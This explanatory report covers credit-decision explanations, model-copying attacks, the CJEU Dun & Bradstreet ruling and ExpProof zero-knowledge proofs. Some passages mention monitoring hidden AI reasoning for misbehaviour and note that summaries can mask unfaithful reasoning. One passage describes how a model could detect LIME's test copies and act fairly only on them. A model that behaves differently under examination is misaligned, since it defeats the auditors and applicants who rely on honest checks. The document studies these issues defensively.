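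If the service adds fresh noise to each reply, a copier can repeat a query and average the replies. Averaging 100 replies typically reduces the noise to a tenth. The applicant usually receives only one reply, with all of its noise. When the bank and bureau explained Ana's score together, low debt contributed 0.12 and good history 0.08. If noise lowered the first by 0.03 and raised the second by 0.03, their order would reverse, and Ana would receive a less faithful explanation than one a copier could calculate by averaging.

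**Differential privacy** limits how much any one record can affect a result, usually by adding a measured amount of noise during training. If the bank trains its model this way, explanations calculated only from the model have the same protection. An explanation method that also uses real customers' records, for example as a baseline, needs separate protection for them. Differential privacy in training doesn't stop somebody from copying the model or working out Ana's finances from her letter. It can also make predictions and explanations worse, and move the decision boundary so that the changes suggested to applicants are less practical.

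Generating counterfactuals with differential privacy can protect the model itself from being copied. Ezzeddine and colleagues found that it reduced attackers' success at copying the model to nearer the level they reach without counterfactuals, but it also made the counterfactuals less useful.

**Coarser explanations** return less information, such as one counterfactual instead of five, or a reason without a number. They protect the model if the missing details are hard to obtain elsewhere. When Magara and colleagues withheld LIME's ranges, one Autolycus copy's agreement with a crop classifier fell from 80.4 to 39.5 per cent, but their own method reached 91.6 per cent without asking for explanations. Withholding the ranges would therefore have given honest users less information without stopping a determined copier.

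A coarser explanation sometimes disadvantages the applicant very little. Ben, for example, can do without the gradient. Giving him only one counterfactual could disadvantage him more, because he may be unable to make the change it suggests.

None of these methods protects a letter after the bank has sent it. The bank should store and share explanations as carefully as the financial data they describe, and it can do so without making them less accurate.

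### Why companies withhold reasoning text

A language model's written reasoning can be much more useful to a rival than its final answer. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. If the bank's model answers only "refuse", a rival has one word to learn from, but if it also writes out how it added up Ben's outgoings and compared them with his income, the rival can train a model to imitate each step.

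The Chinese company DeepSeek showed the value of such text with its models in January 2025. It used about 800,000 examples generated with its reasoning model, R1, to train smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent of problems from a mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's examples, solved 47 per cent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning text, since DeepSeek did not report a model trained only on R1's final answers.

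OpenAI had already decided to hide the model's reasoning when it introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It showed users a summary instead, citing user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI argued that, for monitoring to work, it must not train the reasoning to look acceptable, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered text. Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but its Claude 4 models, released that May, summarized longer reasoning. Anthropic says in its documentation that the summaries help prevent misuse.

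Companies have since made more specific accusations about rivals. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI models' outputs, and it repeated the accusation to a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026. The same month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusers have a commercial interest in these claims, and outsiders can't inspect the account records.

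If Anthropic's figures are right, each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy customer could easily reach, so limits on each account would have done little. Anthropic also said that some users prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. A rival can collect this text even when the company hides the original reasoning, although it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

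It is hard to judge how much protection withholding the text provides. Oksuz and colleagues found few well-developed studies of privacy attacks on explanations from language models. They recommend training one copy on answers alone and another on the same number of answers with reasoning, then measuring the difference.

Outside researchers can't check what the model wrote if they see only a summary. The hint tests described earlier need the full reasoning, which both models in Anthropic's 2025 study showed. If a summary leaves out the hint, researchers can't tell whether the model or the summarizer omitted it. A summary could also tidy up a confused argument and make the reasoning look more reliable than it was.

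Researchers can still run tests that need only the answers, such as changing Ben's postcode. They can also study models whose full reasoning is public, but the results may not apply to the model the bank uses. A company could give selected researchers the full text under a confidentiality agreement. They could then repeat the hint tests on the model itself, but the company would still choose who got access and might restrict what they could publish.

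## Can a decision be explained and checked while the model stays secret?

A company may refuse to explain a model's decision on the grounds that the explanation would reveal a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to protect it. A credit-scoring formula can easily meet this definition. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided what a credit agency must explain even when it claims trade secrecy.

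### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her finances automatically and found them too weak. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency went to court, claiming trade secrecy. It lost in October 2019. The agency had sent CK a score and told her that certain facts about her had "equal weighting", but the court found that this didn't explain how it had reached the score.

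The judgment was final, but CK still got no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided the agency had done enough, although the agency had sent her nothing new since the judgment. CK then went to another court, the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula and the value the formula gave to each fact about her. So that CK could check these, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

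The agency had told CK that her credit was very good, yet the operator had refused her because of that agency's assessment. The Vienna court therefore had good reason to want the explanation checked. It reasoned that a right to an explanation is useless if companies can send false ones, and it asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires.

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that people in CK's position can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and clear enough for them to contest the decision, however complicated the calculation is. A company can't meet this duty by handing over an algorithm or describing every step of the calculation, because most people could not understand the decision from either. The CJEU therefore did not adopt the expert's list.

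It suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how much different data would have changed the result. In Ben's case, the bank could tell him, without disclosing the formula, that a good income would have raised his score from 0.4 to 0.9.

The CJEU also ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled that such a blanket rule is incompatible with the GDPR.

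### How authorities and courts applied the ruling

Two weeks later, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular to the trade body for the country's credit agencies. It warned that a general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough, because the explanation has to address the individual case. Agencies that failed to explain their scores or to cooperate with the authority could be fined. According to a later credit-scoring decision, published by the privacy group noyb (2025), a company had breached the same duty by not telling a man whether it made automated decisions or how they worked.

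In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the German regional court LG Bayreuth specified what a credit agency had to explain to a loan applicant. She had applied to several banks for loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, and all had refused her. The agency had sent the banks her scores but had explained only in general terms what affects a score, such as missed payments and frequent changes of address. The court ordered it to tell her which data it had used for each score and what the score would have been without each item. It also awarded her €3,000 in damages and held that trade secrecy was no defence.

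In effect, the court ordered the agency to remove one input at a time. This method fails when either of two inputs would be enough, a problem the court partly anticipated. If several similar items each make no difference alone, the agency must group them and report the score without the group. For example, if any one of three missed payments would trigger the same penalty, the claimant would still learn how much the three together lowered her score. But the rule covers only items of the same kind, so it might not help somebody whose good income and good savings would each be enough to get the loan.

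The order also doesn't define what it means to calculate a score "without" an item. If the bank left out Ben's income by setting it to 0, his score would stay at 0.4, because his income is already 0. If the bank instead averaged his scores with a good and a poor income, he would get 0.65, which is enough for a loan. An agency could comply with the order using either method, but the first would suggest to Ben that his income didn't matter, and the second that it mattered a lot.

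Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the CJEU's ruling in May 2025. According to PPC Land (2025), in *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, a credit agency had claimed that its scoring method was secret, but had never shown which parts were secret or submitted them for review, despite repeated requests. The court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to explain itself. The agency had also denied holding any specific scores for the man who complained, but the proceedings revealed that it had sent scores for him to other companies in 2016 and 2018.

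In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), held that the right applies only to a concrete automated decision that significantly affected the person. It overturned a judgment in favour of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up. The lower court had thought it enough that such a score could lead to a refusal, and had not established that there was such a decision. Ben would pass the higher court's test because the bank refused him. Somebody who merely suspects that an agency rates them badly could not use this right to find out why.

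### The AI Act and American credit rules

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. The GDPR right concerns decisions made solely by automated means, but *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide by Agent Liability EU, notes that the newer right also covers decisions involving a person. Ben could therefore use it even if officer 7 had studied his file carefully. He would have to ask the bank, not the company that built the model. Article 86 applies to most AI systems the Act lists as high-risk, and these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as the trade association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

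It is unclear whether lenders already have to comply with Article 86. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the requirements for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The postponed requirements are in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August. But the rule that defines high-risk systems is in the postponed part, so a lender could argue that Article 86 does not require it to explain its decisions until December 2027.

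A Bulgarian court has asked the CJEU about Article 86 in a case between the phone company Yettel and a customer. The questions, summarized in Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), include whether a court can make a company hand over its source code and algorithm. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) argued in May that the case could not yet succeed under Article 86.

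American lenders have a narrower duty, which applies whether or not a computer made the decision. They must give an applicant the principal reasons for refusing credit, but the official commentary on the regulation says they need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Ben's notice might say only that his income was insufficient for the amount he requested. That reveals almost nothing about the model, so the bank has little need to claim trade secrecy. But Ben would not learn how much more he needed to earn, and he could not check that income was the real reason.

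The same problem remains in Europe. CK has a right to a true explanation, but she can't compare it with the agency's model. She needs an authority or a court to make the comparison, or some way to check the explanation without seeing the model.

### How a company could cheat

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets applicants check part of an explanation themselves. It is meant for cases where the company has a reason to mislead them. For instance, a bank that discriminates against some applicants would prefer to send them an explanation they can't use against it in court.

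The bank could cheat by using one model to refuse Ben and a less objectionable one to produce his explanation. It could replace the model after an auditor had approved it. It could also use the right model but choose a convenient neighbourhood width for LIME, or run LIME with many random seeds and send Ben whichever result it liked best.

An applicant might try to detect false explanations from the bank by collecting many predictions and explanations and looking for contradictions. Yadav and colleagues consider this unrealistic for one applicant, who usually has only one of each. They also think it unfair to make the applicant do all the checking.

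### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

ExpProof uses two tools from cryptography. The first is a commitment, a short string of characters that the bank calculates from its model's weights and publishes. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank can't later find different weights that match it. The bank can't change its model secretly, because it would have to publish a new commitment.

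A commitment normally includes a secret random number as well as the weights. Otherwise, a competitor could guess the weights and check each guess. The original loan formula has five numbers, all multiples of 0.1. A competitor who knew that each was between 0 and 0.9 would have only 100,000 formulas to try.

The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball, and Ben, who is colour-blind, suspects that they are identical. He holds them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them to her again, and she tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one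 is red.

The bank's software turns each step of a calculation into equations. It then produces a small file, the proof, which shows that the bank knows weights that satisfy all the equations. A correctly generated proof always passes the check, and a false one has a negligible chance of passing.

### How ExpProof explains a decision

The bank starts by publishing commitments to its weights and to a random number. The model's architecture, such as the number of layers, is public. The bank can either publish the LIME settings or commit to them. Publishing them is better for applicants, because a commitment shows that the settings are fixed but not that they are sensible.

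Each explanation then takes five steps:

1. The applicant sends an application and a random number of their own.
2. The bank adds the two random numbers together and uses the result to generate the altered copies of the application. Neither side can choose the copies, because neither controls the sum.
3. The bank runs the model on the application and on every copy, and LIME fits its linear formula to the results.
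4. The bank returns the decision, the most important coefficients and a proof.
5. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitments.

If the check succeeds, the committed model made the prediction and produced the outputs that LIME used, and the bank ran LIME correctly with the agreed settings. The applicant learns nothing about the weights beyond what the prediction and the explanation reveal. A competitor can still use predictions and explanations to copy the model, as the previous section describes, and knowing the architecture may help.

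Proving a calculation takes far longer than doing it, so Yadav and colleagues look for shortcuts. One concerns LIME's regression, which searches for the coefficients that minimize a total made up of the errors and a penalty for large coefficients. The proof doesn't repeat the search. Instead, the bank supplies its coefficients with a second set of numbers, which give a lower limit that no choice of coefficients can beat:

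bank's total − best possible total ≤ bank's total − lower limit

If the bank's total is 0.051 and the lower limit is 0.050, its coefficients give a total within 0.001 of the best possible one. The proof only has to show that this gap is small enough.

### Proof times and sizes

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three standard datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 inputs. They used small neural networks with 16 units in each hidden layer, and random forests of five or six trees. Each explanation used 300 altered copies and reported five inputs.

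Yadav and colleagues compared several versions of LIME, which drew the copies either from a bell curve around the applicant or evenly from a box, and either gave closer copies more weight or weighted them all equally. The versions were about equally faithful, probably because all the copies were already close to the applicant. They therefore recommend the bell curve with equal weights, which avoids the extra work of proving each weight.

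They also tested BorderLIME, which is meant for applicants so far from the decision threshold that all the nearby copies may get the same decision. It searches in several random directions for the nearest point with a different decision and runs LIME there. Its explanations were at least as faithful as standard LIME's, but the proof also has to cover the search. The table gives average results for the recommended settings.

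| Model | Method | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

Checking is quick enough for a phone app, but the bank needs more powerful hardware. The tests ran on a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory. At 1.17 minutes each, producing a thousand explanations would take about 20 hours, although the software was not optimised to use the processors in parallel. Rounding the weights for the proof system also reduced the neural networks' accuracy by about 1 per cent.

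These times are a poor guide to proof times for large models, because the neural networks had fewer than a thousand weights, whereas a large language model can have billions. Other researchers have built systems that prove single predictions, including one for language models, but a LIME explanation with 300 copies requires 301 predictions. If proving each one took ten minutes, a single explanation would take more than two days. Yadav and colleagues found that explanations became more faithful with 5,000 copies, but more copies would also make the proofs slower, and they report proof times only for 300.

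### A valid proof of a bad explanation

The proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly, but even a correct run can describe the model badly. Every poorly fitting explanation in Patel's census experiment could have come with a valid proof. An applicant might trust a poor explanation more because of the proof, so the bank should report how well the formula fits and prove that figure too.

A proof also can't show that the data were correct. In ExpProof the applicant can see which inputs the proof covers, so Ben would notice if the bank had used the wrong income. But he couldn't tell whether the bureau's figures for his debt and history were correct, because the proof doesn't check them. To check them, he would need a record of where they came from.

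The proof also doesn't show that the model is fair. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could train a model to make biased decisions and still produce explanations that hide the bias. LIME's altered copies often don't resemble real applications, so a model could learn to detect them and treat only the copies fairly. The proof would still pass because the bank would be using the same committed model throughout. Cryptographers have developed separate proofs that a model meets a fairness measure or that its owner trained it in a stated way, but ExpProof doesn't include them.

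All applicants must also receive the same commitment. If the bank gave Ana one commitment and Ben another, both their proofs could pass the check even though the bank had used a different model for each. A regulator could prevent this by keeping a public register of commitments and their dates.

In CK's case, a proof might have exposed the contradiction, but only if the phone operator had also received one. Otherwise, the agency could have proved to CK that its committed model rated her highly and still sent the operator a poor score from another source. If the operator had accepted only scores with a proof, both scores would have had to come from the same model and the same data about her.

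### Proving a simpler explanation

The CJEU's suggestion may be better suited to zero-knowledge proofs than LIME is. To prove that Ben would have got a loan with a good income, the bank needs to prove only two predictions, one for his real application and one for the altered version. The proved statement is exactly true of the committed model, so there is no need to check whether a linear formula fits. An explanation like the one ordered in Bayreuth, which gives a score with each item omitted in turn, would require proving 24 predictions for a model with 23 inputs, provided the bank first published what it substitutes for a missing item.

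Both should take much less computation than proving LIME's 301 predictions. Systems for proving single predictions already exist, although Yadav and colleagues did not test this use. The bank could still mislead Ben by choosing which true statement to prove. It might tell him about a change he can't make and leave out an easier one. To rule this out, it would have to prove that no smaller change works, which takes many more predictions when there are many inputs.

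### Confidential inspection

A court or data protection authority can examine the secret material itself. Under the GDPR, authorities can demand all the information they need, and their staff must keep it confidential even after leaving the job. EU law on trade secrets also lets courts limit documents and hearings to a few people and publish judgments with the secret passages removed. Those rules were written for lawsuits over the misuse of secrets, and they require that at least one person from each side, as well as its lawyers, have access. The Vienna court looked to these rules for guidance when it asked whether it could examine the agency's secrets without showing them to CK.

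An inspector can check things that ExpProof can't. They can compare Ben's income with his bank statements, read the training data, question staff and test whether LIME's formula fits. They can also use other people's records, which CK could not see for privacy reasons. If the agency's stated rule reproduced the scores of several hundred other people, the agency would be unlikely to have invented it for her. The rule could still rely on the wrong inputs, as "lend to northerners" did, but an inspector with the model could test that by changing one input at a time.

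Inspectors can also find things that a company denies having. The Austrian man's scores became known only in court. A proof system would not have helped him, because a company that denies having a score won't offer to prove how the score was calculated.

But CK would have to trust the inspector to be competent and careful. The City of Vienna accepted that the agency had explained enough, even though the agency had added nothing since losing in court. Inspection can also be slow. CK waited more than five years between the final Austrian judgment and the CJEU's ruling, and the other Austrian case took over six years from complaint to judgment. An authority can't carry out an inspection for every applicant, and the company may change its model afterwards.

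Combining the two approaches could reduce some of the weaknesses of each. An inspector could examine the model and its training data once, in confidence, and confirm that the model matches the bank's published commitment. Each applicant could then check a proof that the bank used the approved model in their case. Applicants would still depend on the inspector's judgement of the model, but the bank could no longer replace the model unnoticed. The inspector would also have to review cases where a loan officer overruled the score, since a proof about the model doesn't cover the officer's decision.
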